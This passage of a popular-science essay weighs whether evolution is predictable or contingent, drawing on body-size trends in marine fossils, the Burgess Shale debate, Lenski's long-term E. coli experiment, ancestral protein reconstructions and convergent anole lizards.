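Size is much easier to measure than complexity. Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, holds that animal lineages tend to get bigger. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015) tested it in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals* on 17,208 genera (groups of closely related species) from the past 542 million years. They took most of the measurements from pictures in a 50-volume reference work on fossil invertebrates (Stanford News, *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds*, 2015). The sample covers five major groups of animals and nearly three-quarters of all marine genera known from fossils.

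Average body volume rose by a factor of 150, which makes an animal of the same shape about five times as long. The largest volume rose by a factor of more than 100,000, while the smallest fell by a factor of less than ten. A rising maximum with no rise in the minimum resembles Gould's random walk, so the team simulated the alternatives. *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2014) had already described three models. In the first, descendants were equally likely to be larger or smaller than their ancestors, with no limits on size. The second added a lower limit, as in *Full House*. The third, which made larger descendants more likely, fitted best. The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better* reports that the team ran its simulations about 10,000 times, and that neither of the first two models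 could produce the increase in the fossils.

So Gould's explanation fails for the size of marine animals. Most of the increase in average size came from classes that were already large early on and later split into more genera than the others did, rather than from growth in every lineage. Suppose a sea contains ten genera with a body volume of 1 ml and ten with a body volume of 100 ml, for an average of about 50 ml. If the large kind diversifies into ninety genera and the small kind stays at ten, the average rises to about 90 ml, although no genus has changed size.

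Nobody knows why the larger classes did better. Large animals may move faster, burrow deeper or catch bigger prey, but Heim and colleagues also suggested that rising oxygen in shallow seas made large bodies possible. If interactions between predators and prey always favor large animals, the trend should recur in other replays of evolution, but if it depended on oxygen, it should recur only where oxygen rises in a similar way.

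Jonathan Payne, who led the project, told The Christian Science Monitor that the trend is no use for predicting the size of species even ten million years ahead, because other influences outweigh it. The largest animal in the data is 100 trillion times the volume of the smallest, and both are alive now. Horses show similar variation on a smaller scale. For their first 35 million years, they weighed between about 10 and 50 kg. After that, some lineages grew, some stayed the same and some shrank. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, horse evolution would not look like a steady increase in size.

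### Brains and parasites

People who expect evolution to lead to intelligence usually care more about brains than about bodies. Mammals have large brains for their size, and in 2022 the palaeontologist Ornella Bertrand and colleagues studied how these evolved by scanning fossil skulls from the period after an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs other than birds, 66 million years ago. For roughly the first ten million years, mammals' brains shrank relative to their bodies, because their bodies were growing faster. Several lineages later independently evolved much larger brains, especially the parts that process the senses. Many biologists had assumed that relative brain size rose steadily. Bertrand and colleagues think that larger bodies helped first, while the survivors were moving into empty habitats, and that larger brains helped once competition became intense.

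Mammals had millions of years in which to evolve greater intelligence, but mostly they evolved larger bodies, which is hard to reconcile with a constant drive towards intelligence. Large brains seem to be a fairly common response to certain conditions that don't always hold, rather than the result of luck in a single lineage.

Whether such a trend is driven also affects what to expect next. If something favours bigger brains in most primates, humans might well evolve even bigger ones. If the trend is passive, a species at the top of the range is as likely to evolve a smaller brain as a bigger one. Brains in the human lineage roughly tripled in volume over about three million years, but *Homo floresiensis*, a small human relative that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's.

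Other animals have become simpler in nearly every respect. *Sacculina* is a barnacle that lives inside crabs. Its larva swims like the larvae of other barnacles, but the adult is a network of root-like threads with no legs and no gut. Simplification also occurs in animals that aren't parasites. The number of skull bones in vertebrates has fallen over time, as Jones and colleagues mention, and it fell especially far in the lineage leading to mammals. These examples refute the idea that evolution always adds parts, but selected examples of gains or losses can't show whether the two balance. As McShea argues, that takes an unbiased sample.

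### Was survival in the Cambrian a lottery?

Gould's case for contingency in *Wonderful Life* rested on the Burgess Shale, a rock formation in British Columbia that preserves soft-bodied animals from about 508 million years ago. Charles Walcott, who discovered the fossils in 1909, placed them in groups that are still alive. Decades later, the Cambridge geologist Harry Whittington and his younger colleagues Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris re-examined the fossils. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Burgess Shale Changed Our View of Evolution*, they concluded that the rocks contained phyla new to science. A phylum is one of the broadest divisions of animals, such as the molluscs or the arthropods.

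Gould concluded that animals had more basic body plans in the Cambrian than they have now, and that most of these plans then died out. He saw no sign that the survivors were better built, and compared their survival to a lottery. *Pikaia*, a small swimming animal, was close to the ancestry of vertebrates. With different luck its kind might have disappeared, and fish, mammals and people would never have evolved.

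Many of the strange animals soon proved less unusual than they had seemed. *Hallucigenia*, which seemed to walk on stilts and wave tentacles from its back, had been reconstructed upside down. It is a relative of the velvet worms that live in tropical forests today. Palaeontologists now place several others, including the five-eyed *Opabinia*, on early side branches near the arthropods. In 1992, Briggs and colleagues compared Burgess arthropods with modern ones and found about the same amount of variety in each, which contradicts Gould's picture of a great early range that later shrank. But McShea notes that the early arthropods reached this variety in about 50 million years, and their descendants added little to it in the next 450 million.

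Gould credited some remarks by Conway Morris on one of the animals, *Wiwaxia*, as part of the inspiration for *Wonderful Life*. Conway Morris later examined the basis for Gould's conclusions in *The Crucible of Creation*, which American Scientist's *Cambrian Conflict* (1998) called an assault on them. Conway Morris argued that the odd fossils help show how the living phyla are related, and that losing particular lineages matters less than Gould thought because other lineages often evolve similar features.

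The reclassification weakens Gould's claim about the number of body plans much more than his claim about luck, because a distant relative of the arthropods can die out by accident as easily as the only member of a separate phylum. But Gould had little direct evidence for luck. He argued that an expert visiting the Cambrian seas could not have predicted which lineages would survive. That doesn't show that survival was a matter of luck, just as a chess game isn't decided by chance because someone who doesn't know the rules can't pick the winner halfway through. *Pikaia* is also a weaker example than it once seemed. Chinese rocks about ten million years older contain animals that were already recognisably fish-like, so the vertebrates' future did not depend on this one Canadian species.

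Maynard Smith took a middle position. He agreed with Gould that nobody could have predicted which phyla would survive, but wrote "I just don't know" about whether a rerun of evolution would produce thinking creatures of some sort.

### What mass extinctions add

Mass extinctions, the brief periods when a large share of all species disappears, gave Gould better evidence of the role of luck. Adapting to life in the Cretaceous could not have prepared dinosaurs for an asteroid. In Gould's view, these "largely random and highly contingent" events break the link between what selection favours from day to day and what survives over millions of years.

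Calling survival random is too strong, however. In the 1980s the palaeontologist David Jablonski compared clams and snails that survived the end-Cretaceous extinction with those that did not. Genera with many species usually last longer than others, but in this extinction they had no advantage. Genera found in many parts of the world were more likely to survive. Survival therefore had causes, but they were different from the ones that mattered in ordinary times. A group could do well for a hundred million years and then die out because of a feature that had never been a handicap.

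A mass extinction can also end one trend and start another. Many dinosaur lineages had been getting larger, and after they died out, mammals began getting larger. Most early bird lineages had also been getting larger, but the only birds to survive came from a line that had been getting smaller. In the sea, however, average animal size rose 150-fold over a period that included the five largest mass extinctions. A trend can therefore continue through mass extinctions even if the groups that show it change, though this one could have ended if the extinctions had happened to remove the larger classes.

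### Only one history

Fossils record a single run of evolution. They show that mammals diversified after the dinosaurs died out, and we can reasonably infer that the dinosaurs had been holding them back. They can't show whether some dinosaur or mammal would have evolved a large brain a little later if the dinosaurs had survived. Heim and colleagues ran a simple branching model thousands of times. Their results are good evidence that drift did not cause the increase in size, but they don't show how often real evolution would repeat it.

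Maynard Smith compared the problem to a game of bridge. Every hand is very improbable in advance, but none is surprising once dealt unless somebody predicted it. The nineteenth-century geologist Nathaniel Shaler had argued that human evolution was so unlikely that something must have guided it, and the philosopher William James replied that a single fact has "no relation of probability at all". His reply also applies to people who treat the single appearance of human intelligence as proof that it was inevitable, or that it was a fluke. Biologists can test explanations of repeated events, such as the loss of sex in some species, by checking whether the same causes were present each time, but they can't do this for the origin of language, which happened only once as far as anyone knows.

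## Experiments that rerun evolution in the laboratory

Gould thought it "bad news" that nobody could replay the whole history of life, but biologists can rerun short stretches of evolution with organisms that reproduce quickly. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) suits this well because it can go through six or seven generations a day, and a single cell can found any number of identical populations. Frozen cells also revive when thawed, so a researcher can restart evolution from an ancestor that lived years earlier.

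### Three kinds of replay

In a *parallel replay*, identical populations evolve side by side in identical conditions. Any differences between them must come from chance.

Researchers use a *replay from frozen ancestors* to find when an outcome became likely. They freeze samples of a population at regular intervals. If something unusual evolves, they thaw samples from different dates and let each one evolve again many times. An outcome that could have happened at any time should recur about equally often from every sample, whereas one that depended on an earlier mutation should recur mostly from samples that already contain that mutation.

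In a *historical difference experiment*, researchers let populations evolve separately, then move them all to the same new environment. If the populations end up alike, selection in the new environment has outweighed their different pasts.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and some multicellular organisms. Parallel replays were used in 35 of the studies, historical difference experiments in 14 and replays from frozen ancestors in only 5 (a few studies used more than one design). We can't use the survey to estimate how often evolution repeats itself, because Blount and colleagues chose the studies for their variety and did not combine the results statistically. In these studies, though, populations in the same conditions usually improved in similar ways. They differed more in their traits than in their fitness, and most in their genes. Some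 differences were large. For example, when Collins and Bell grew five populations of algae in air rich in carbon dioxide, the algae adapted in two very different ways.

Genetic changes sometimes repeat too. *Full-length genomes evolve in parallel in a long-term evolution experiment with phage* (Regoes, 2026) reports on four populations of a virus that infects bacteria, followed for 412 generations. The researchers sequenced more than 80,000 genomes, of which 884 were distinct. The populations mostly contained different mixtures of genomes, but several complete genomes evolved independently in more than one population. This happened much less in computer simulations without selection. The virus has only about 5,400 letters of DNA, compared with more than four million in *E. coli*, so it has far fewer possible mutations.

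### Lenski's twelve populations

The best-known parallel replay began in February 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single clone. Six of them carry a one-letter change in their DNA that turns their colonies white instead of red on a test plate. The change doesn't affect their growth in the experiment, but it lets researchers tell two competing populations apart.

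Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask of broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, before the glucose runs out. Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. No bacteria arrive from outside, those in the flasks do not exchange genes, and the conditions stay the same, so the populations change only through mutation, selection and drift.

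All 12 populations now grow much faster on glucose than their ancestor did, and all have larger cells. Zachary Blount reported in American Scientist (2017) that their fitness was remarkably similar after 60,000 generations, though not identical. Useful mutations occurred in many of the same genes, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Half of the populations evolved defects in DNA repair that greatly raised their mutation rates, and all 12 vary considerably in how well they grow on foods other than glucose. In several flasks, two or more lineages have coexisted for long periods, although Lenski had expected the best competitor to eliminate the rest.

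The bacteria have not reached a final state even in these constant conditions. Lenski's team measures fitness as the growth rate of evolved bacteria relative to that of thawed ancestors competing with them, so the ancestor's fitness is 1. In 2013 they found that the formula *w* = (1 + *bt*)^*a* described average fitness *w* after *t* generations better than a curve that levels off. With their estimates of *a* (about 0.095) and *b* (about 0.005), fitness reaches 1.7 after 50,000 generations and 2.1 after 500,000. Each further tenfold increase in time raises it by about another 24%. Improvement keeps slowing, but the formula has no maximum. It may fail over very long periods, but according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, it accurately described all of the first 50,000 generations.

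### Growth on citrate

The broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* can feed on citrate only without oxygen, because when oxygen is present it doesn't make the protein that carries citrate into the cell. Microbiologists use this limitation to help identify the species. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, a researcher in Lenski's laboratory noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Some of its bacteria had evolved the ability to grow on citrate at around generation 31,000, and their descendants had multiplied.

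This could have resulted from one extremely rare mutation that might have occurred in any flask at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. Blount, then a graduate student, tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and letting them evolve again, thousands of times in all. Over nearly three years and more than 40 trillion cells, the ability evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. If half the cells had come from before generation 20,000 and timing made no difference, the chance of this would have been about one in 130,000. Even the later bacteria usually failed to evolve the ability, so their history had made it more likely but far from certain.

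Blount and other researchers then worked out much of what had happened:

1. Early in the population's history, some bacteria evolved to eat glucose faster but leaked acetate, a by-product that is also food.
2. Shortly before generation 20,000, a mutant appeared that switched from glucose to acetate early.
3. Two later mutations made some of its descendants better at processing acetate.
4. At about generation 31,000, a stretch of DNA was copied next to itself, which put the gene for the citrate carrier under the control of a switch that works in the presence of oxygen.

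Cells process citrate and acetate through the same chemical cycle, so adapting to acetate happened to prepare these bacteria for citrate. Without the last acetate mutation, taking in citrate would have harmed them. Several of the other populations had some of the earlier acetate mutations, but none had the full set. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues found that a mutation that increased the activity of the enzyme citrate synthase helped the first citrate users survive. Once the bacteria had become good at using citrate, the increased activity became a disadvantage, and mutations that reduced it were beneficial.

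Competition explains part of the delay. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found that using citrate would have slightly benefited the original ancestor. But in the early generations, mutants that grew much better on glucose were spreading so quickly that they would have outcompeted a mutant with a small advantage. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful for a time. By generation 31,000 it was slightly useful again, and competition had slowed enough for the first weak citrate users to survive and improve.

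### Was the citrate result really contingent?

In 2016, Scott Minnich, Carolyn Hovde and a colleague reported 46 citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, some obtained within about 12 generations, after keeping bacteria for long periods in conditions where citrate was the main food left. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, again question whether Lenski's original result shows that the ability depends on a rare history. They attribute the long wait to the design of his experiment, in which the bacteria received fresh glucose every day and a new citrate user had only a few hours to benefit before the next transfer.

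They are right that *E. coli* does not need tens of thousands of generations to evolve this ability. But Blount compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions, and only the late ones evolved it. The result was therefore contingent in Lenski's flasks, even though strong direct selection can produce it quickly elsewhere. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, describes the dispute as more about semantics than science, but it does show that nobody can say how probable a trait is without specifying the environment.

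### Other replays from the same experiment

In another of the 12 populations, two lineages competed early in the experiment, and the eventual winner was initially less fit. Woods and colleagues replayed the contest from frozen samples and found that this lineage had won because it was more likely to acquire mutations with large benefits. One of its existing mutations interacted well with a later one. But this potential didn't help the lineage survive while it was behind, so it could have died out before the better mutation arose.

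Some changes don't recur at all. After citrate users evolved, they coexisted for more than 10,000 generations with bacteria that still lived on glucose and the citrate users' by-products, until those bacteria went extinct. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction*, expected that the citrate users had evolved the ability to eliminate them. But in 20 replays from each of two frozen samples, the other bacteria survived all 40 times. They could even re-establish themselves when added back after the extinction. The team concluded that an accidental disturbance in the laboratory had probably killed them. Without the replays, a biologist could easily have attributed the extinction to competition.

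Lenski passed the experiment to Jeffrey Barrick at the University of Texas in 2022. Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that Barrick has since brought it back to Michigan State, where it restarted in September 2025 at 82,000 generations. The laboratory froze the samples for generation 82,500 that November, and at its usual pace the experiment would be near 85,000 by the end of 2026. The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *80,000 Generations* reports that the citrate population is about 2,500 generations behind most of the others because of past contamination. No other population has evolved to grow on citrate.

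At generation 80,500, one of the six populations that should form white colonies was also producing red ones. Barrick (2025), in *LTEE Updates*, includes an account by the laboratory's manager, Alexa Morton, who at first suspected contamination. Sequencing showed that a mutation had exactly reversed the one-letter change that separated the two groups in 1988. Fewer than 300 generations later, all 54 colonies on a test plate were red. Selection had not favoured the reversal itself, which has no effect on growth in the flasks. It presumably spread because the same cells carried a useful mutation elsewhere in their DNA.

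### Different histories in the same environment

An early historical difference experiment also used the 12 populations. Michael Travisano and colleagues took one clone from each population after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and grew all 36 on a different sugar, maltose. At first their fitness varied widely, because mutations that had been equally useful on glucose had different effects on maltose. After 1,000 generations, the populations that started with low fitness had largely caught up with the rest.

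Cell size, which mattered less to fitness, continued to depend much more on chance and history. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, in which populations become similar in fitness but keep traces of their past in their genes. The populations in the maltose experiment had also not evolved apart for long, since all 36 shared an ancestor that had lived only 2,000 generations earlier. Blount and colleagues conclude that selection is less able to make populations alike if they have evolved apart for longer or in more different environments. However, Burch and Chao found that even two closely related viruses had very different capacities for further improvement.

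Evolution can also depend on history and still be predictable. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency* (2024) reports both in starving bacteria. If a mutation is useful only after an earlier one, and the earlier one nearly always occurs, the later mutation depends on history but will still appear in almost every replay.

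### A replay with computer programs

Experimenters can control history even more closely with digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. In 2003, Lenski and three colleagues started 50 populations from a program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs earned extra processing time for performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest operation, which tests whether two numbers match at each digit, earned the most. This operation evolved in 23 of the 50 populations, and the successful programs performed it in different ways.

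The team then ran another 50 populations, rewarding only the hardest operation, and none of them evolved it. In the earlier runs, the simpler operations had supplied parts that evolution could reuse. In one successful lineage, the final step also depended on the mutation just before it, which had sharply reduced fitness. So a complex ability can evolve fairly repeatably when there are useful steps on the way to it, but is very unlikely to evolve without them. But the experimenters chose which steps to reward, so the 46% success rate doesn't show how often nature provides such steps.

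### Resurrected proteins

Joseph Thornton's laboratory, now at the University of Chicago, reconstructs ancient proteins to study how animal proteins have diverged over hundreds of millions of years, far longer than the decades that bacteria have been evolving in flasks. The researchers compare related proteins in living species, infer the most likely sequence of their common ancestor, and make the gene for it. The reconstructions may contain errors, so they often repeat their tests with other plausible sequences.

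In an early study, the laboratory examined the receptor that lets human cells respond to the stress hormone cortisol. More than 400 million years ago, its ancestor responded to several hormones. Five mutations made it specific to cortisol, but when the researchers put only these five into the older protein, it stopped responding to any hormone. To work, it also needed other mutations that had no effect on hormone sensitivity by themselves. As with the acetate mutations, the later role of these "permissive" mutations cannot explain why they spread. The laboratory searched for other mutations that could have replaced them and found none.

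Even if the modern receptor was a very lucky outcome, as that result suggests, its function may not have been, because a function can be common even if each way of achieving it is rare. In 2017, Tyler Starr, Lora Picton and Thornton explored the alternatives for an ancient protein that had evolved to recognise a new DNA sequence. They made versions with every combination of the 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, at four important positions, for a total of 160,000. More than 800 of these performed the new function at least as well as the version that evolved in nature. All of them still needed permissive mutations, though not always the ones that occurred in history. Which alternatives were within easy reach also depended on the starting sequence.

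### Separating chance from history

The previous study mapped possible outcomes but did not let the proteins evolve. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) evolved proteins from a family that helps control cell death. Some members bind two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while others bind only BID. The team started with six proteins, some from living species and some reconstructed ancestral ones. Three had to lose the ability to bind NOXA, and the other three had to gain it.

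Xie and colleagues put the gene for each protein into a virus that infects bacteria. They engineered the bacteria so that the virus could reproduce well only if its protein bound the right partner and avoided the wrong one. Each starting protein evolved in four separate populations for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral reproduction. They measured the effect of chance by how much populations with the same starting protein differed from one another. They measured the effect of history, which they call contingency, by how much more populations with different starting proteins differed.

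All 24 populations evolved the required binding, but rarely through the same mutations. Of the 100 mutations that became reasonably common, 73 appeared in only one population, and only four appeared in populations with different starting proteins. On average, two populations with the same starting protein differed in 78% of their mutations, and two with different starting proteins differed in 92%.

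To compare the effects of chance and history, the team calculated the probability that two randomly chosen proteins differ at a given position. This probability was 30% higher between populations that evolved from the same starting protein than within a single population. Different starting proteins raised it by a further 80%, to about 2.3 times the probability within a single population. The effect of history grew with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, and for the most distant ones it was about three times the effect of chance.

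Xie and colleagues also moved successful sets of mutations from one starting protein to another. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations no longer produced the required binding because their effects depended on the rest of the protein, which biologists call *epistasis*.

A function can also become inaccessible to one protein while another that does the same job can still evolve it. The researchers selected some of the proteins to bind NOXA but not BID, a combination that never evolved in nature. Viruses with the human protein MCL-1, which binds both partners, evolved this easily. Two evolved versions of another human protein, BCL-2, also bound both, but viruses that carried them died out under the same selection.

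### How quickly predictions go out of date

Park, Metzger and Thornton (2022), in *Epistatic drift causes gradual decay of predictability in protein evolution*, measured how fast the effects of mutations change. They studied a 76-amino-acid DNA-binding part of the steroid hormone receptors. They made nine versions, seven ancestral and two modern, covering 700 million years of evolution. In each version, they replaced every amino acid in turn with each of the 19 alternatives, giving 1,444 mutations per protein. They put these variants into yeast cells that glowed more brightly when the protein worked better.

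About 60% of the mutations had significantly different effects in different versions, and 22% were harmful in some and beneficial in others. Most effects changed gradually, in no particular direction, as other parts of the protein evolved. Park and colleagues call this *epistatic drift*. It resembles the random walks in the last section, but here the changing quantity is the effect of a mutation.

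They summarised how quickly each mutation's effect changes with a half-life, the amount of sequence change that halves the correlation between the mutation's old and new effects. If the half-life is *h* and the sequence has changed by *d*, the correlation is about 2^(−*d*/*h*). For a half-life of 10%, the correlation is 0.5 after a 10% change in the sequence and 0.125 after a 30% change. At that point, the old effect explains less than 2% of the variation in the new one.

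The half-lives varied widely. For about a quarter of the mutations, the effects in an ancient receptor explained only 10% of the variation in effects in the modern human one. For just over half, they explained 98%. But many of the most predictable mutations always destroyed the protein, and only 5% of all mutations were both tolerable and stable in their effects. Biologists can therefore rule out many changes, but they have much more trouble predicting which of the others will evolve.

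Thornton told the University of Chicago that present-day genes result from "a particular cascade of random but consequential chance events". This describes the genes' sequences reasonably well but their functions less accurately, because selection kept all nine proteins able to bind the same DNA while their sequences changed.

Studies of other proteins find that the effects of mutations can be more stable. *Origins and breadth of pairwise epistasis in an α-helix of β-lactamase TEM-1* (2026) reports interactions between mutations in an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and these interactions have lasted long enough to be detectable in distantly related enzymes. In *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution* (2026), Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues question how far such interactions explain why old changes become difficult to reverse.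 Predictability may therefore decay at very different rates in different proteins.

### What these experiments can't replay

In most of these experiments, fitness or function was more repeatable than the genes behind it, and outcomes became less repeatable as the populations' histories diverged. But the researchers chose what selection would favour. All 24 of Xie's populations evolved the required binding, which showed that proteins could reach a target under strong pressure. In nature nobody sets the target, and a population may never face that pressure.

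The experiments are also short. At 25 years per generation, 82,000 human generations would take about two million years, while animals have existed for more than 500 million. Lenski's flasks also lack predators and changes in climate, which may both have affected how brains evolved.

In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported an experiment that reproduced a simple version of the transition from single cells to multicellular bodies. They repeatedly kept the yeast cells that sank fastest in a tube, and within 60 days all ten populations had evolved clusters of attached cells. This suggests that the first step in the transition can be easy under the right selection, although yeast may have had multicellular ancestors, which could have made it easier. The clusters had no nerve cells, which no laboratory population has yet evolved from ancestors without them.

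## What evolved more than once in nature

Laboratory replays last decades at most, but some lineages in the wild have been adapting separately to similar conditions for millions of years. Biologists can compare them much as Travisano's team compared bacteria with different pasts after moving them all to maltose. When such lineages independently evolve similar traits, biologists call it convergence. Blount and colleagues include pitcher plants among their examples. These plants trap insects in deep, fluid-filled cups, which evolved in several unrelated groups on waterlogged soils with few nutrients.

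Repeated evolution in nature is less controlled than in laboratory experiments. Nobody chose the starting points or recorded the conditions along the way, and two species may be alike only because they inherited a trait from the same ancestor. Biologists therefore need a family tree of the species before they can attribute a resemblance to convergence.

### Anole lizards on four islands

The best-documented case is the anoles, the lizards in Beatty's example. About 140 species live on Caribbean islands, more than three-quarters of them on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Up to 11 species live side by side on Cuba, each in its own part of the habitat. Short-legged species live on twigs, while long-legged ones perch head-down near the base of a tree and jump to the ground to catch insects. Others live in the crown, on the trunk, or in grass and bushes. Biologists recognise six types,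 most of which occur on all four islands.

Each type might have evolved once and then spread, or evolved separately on every island. If twig lizards evolved only once, those on Cuba should be close relatives of those on Puerto Rico. *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (Losos, Jackman and colleagues, 1998) tested this by comparing more than 1,400 letters of DNA across species. With two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not close relatives. The simplest family tree required 17 changes from one type to another. Trees with 15 or 16 changes fitted the DNA about as well, but trees with fewer fitted significantly worse.

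*Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (Mahler, Ingram and colleagues, 2013) measured 100 of the 119 lizard species on the four islands. Because some species in a group this large will look alike by chance, the study compared the real lizards with simulated ones, and found more convergence than chance would produce. With few exceptions, each species had a match on the other islands, according to UC Davis' *Lizards show evolution's predictability*.

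The match is looser in the details of the skeleton. Feiner, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton*, measured 132 features of the limbs, shoulders and hips in 95 species. They tested whether each pair of types differed in the same direction on one island as on another. An angle of 0° would mean exactly the same direction, and 90° would mean no relation. The average angle was 54°. Of 53 comparisons, 52 were significantly below 90°, but only five were indistinguishable from 0°.

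Gould did not accept the anoles as a test of his idea. In an interview, Sridhar's *Revisiting Losos et al. 1998* (2020), Losos recalls that Gould thought the example too recent and too constrained, because *Wonderful Life* was about the origin of animal body plans. The objection seems fair, because the anoles began with similar ancestors some 40 or 50 million years ago and so had similar genes and ways of growing. Their evolution shows that anoles can repeatedly produce the same kinds of anole, but not how likely lizards were to evolve in the first place. Losos wrote in 2010 that such repeated sets of species are rare, and usually involve close relatives on islands or in lakes. *Evolutionary opportunity and the limits of community similarity in replicate radiations* reports that even among anoles, communities on Jamaica and Hispaniola are alike in the lowlands but differ in the highlands.

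### The aye-aye and the woodpecker

Madagascar has no woodpeckers, but grubs live in its dead wood, and a lemur called the aye-aye eats them. A woodpecker hammers into wood with its beak and pulls grubs out with a long, bristly tongue. The aye-aye gnaws into the wood with chisel-like teeth and hooks the grubs out with a long, thin finger. New Caledonia has no woodpeckers either, and a crow there reaches grubs with tools it makes from twigs and leaves.

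Blount and colleagues treat the aye-aye, a lemur, as an example of divergence. It makes its living in roughly the same way as a woodpecker, but its ancestors had teeth and hands instead of a beak. Conway Morris sees convergence. His book *The Runes of Evolution* includes the "woodpeckerlike habits" of lemurs among its examples, according to the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he*. The two sides agree about the anatomy but disagree about how similar two outcomes must be to count as a repeat. Somebody who knew only that Madagascar had grubs and no woodpeckers might well have predicted a specialised grub-eater, but not the long, thin finger that the aye-aye uses to pull grubs out of wood.

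Blount and colleagues also point to New Zealand, which has no native land mammals apart from bats. Its animals included flightless parrots, giant eagles, huge flightless moas and a bat that forages on the ground. Some filled roles that very different animals fill elsewhere, and the fauna as a whole looked little like any other. No New Zealand bird or bat came to fill anything like the human role, but one small, isolated landmass is a poor test of whether animals tend to do so.

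### Conway Morris's case for inevitable humans

In *The Paradoxes of Evolutionary Convergence* (2022), Conway Morris argues that "something like a human" was bound to evolve. His main reason is that very few conceivable ways to build an organism work, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones. His examples include sabre teeth, camera eyes and the fatty coating that speeds up signals in nerves. He also thinks intelligence has converged, in animals such as crows and octopuses.

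One objection is that human evolution depended on a few great transitions that might easily have failed. Conway Morris replies that much of the material for them already existed. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he mentions acetylcholine, which carries signals between nerve cells. The growing tips of bamboo can contain 80 times the concentration found in a rat's brain. This shows that animals did not have to invent acetylcholine to have nerves, but not that nerves were likely, since bamboo has the chemical and never evolved nerves.

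Conway Morris thinks mass extinctions change only the timing of evolution's outcomes. If the asteroid had missed, he argues, a cooling climate would eventually have favoured warm-blooded mammals, and tool-making primates or something similar would have displaced the last dinosaurs. In his view, the extinction brought this forward by about 50 million years. He accepts that the history of the citrate-eating bacteria in Lenski's flasks was contingent, but calls this "of only parochial relevance" because most other microbes can already use citrate.

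Conway Morris is a Christian who looks for consistency between his faith and the history of life, but people can hold his view of intelligence without sharing his religion. *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (Why Evolution Is True, 2011) quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, a well-known atheist, as saying that he and Conway Morris are "very close" on this question.

In *Paleobiologist Simon Conway Morris gives evidence for God from evolution* (2012), Coyne replies that complex human intelligence isn't an example of convergence, because it evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk. He doesn't see how convergence in other traits could make it inevitable. Those traits do matter a little, because if human intelligence requires large brains, grasping limbs and social living, it is more likely in a world where these evolve often. But a combination can be improbable even if most of its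 parts are common. Suppose human intelligence takes five traits, each with an 80% chance of evolving once the earlier ones have evolved. The chance of getting all five is 33%. If one trait has only a 1% chance, the total falls to 0.4%, and it would be only 1% even if the other four were certain to evolve.

Losos mostly sides with Gould. According to the London Review of Books, he argues in *Improbable Destinies* (2017) that humans are an outlier, since no other primate has evolved similar characteristics. The reviewer, the biologist Steven Rose, adds that even if evolution did tend towards intelligence, becoming human would not be the only way to achieve it.

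### The missing count of failures

Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, including three times in the order that contains cats and dogs. How strong a tendency this shows depends on how many lineages had the opportunity to evolve them. If ten did, half of them evolved sabre teeth, but if 500 did, only 1% of them did. Blount and colleagues stress that biologists rarely know how many lineages had such an opportunity. The fossil record doesn't show which lineages might have evolved sabre teeth but didn't.

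Traits and ways of life that evolved only once are just as easy to list. Blount and colleagues name chameleons, kiwis, elephants, octopuses, the platypus and the human lineage. Conway Morris answers that the platypus is less unusual than it looks, because other animals have independently evolved its ability to sense electric fields. But almost any animal can be described as a set of convergent traits, and the question was whether the whole animal evolved more than once. Losos says in Washington University's *Replaying the tape of life: Is it possible?* that it isn't useful to keep adding to the lists of convergent and unique cases, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not in others.

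The anoles are valuable partly because biologists can count both the opportunities for convergence and the times it happened. Six types on four islands make 24 possible outcomes, and 21 of them occurred. This number somewhat overstates convergence, because biologists defined the types by looking at the lizards that had evolved. Nobody has a comparable list of lineages that had the opportunity to evolve human-like intelligence.

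### How independent are two camera eyes?

Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. Their last common ancestor lived around 550 million years ago and had, at most, simple eyespots. The vertebrate retina grows out of the embryo's brain, while the octopus retina forms from the skin, with its light-sensitive cells facing the light. Biologists have long used these eyes as a textbook example of convergence.

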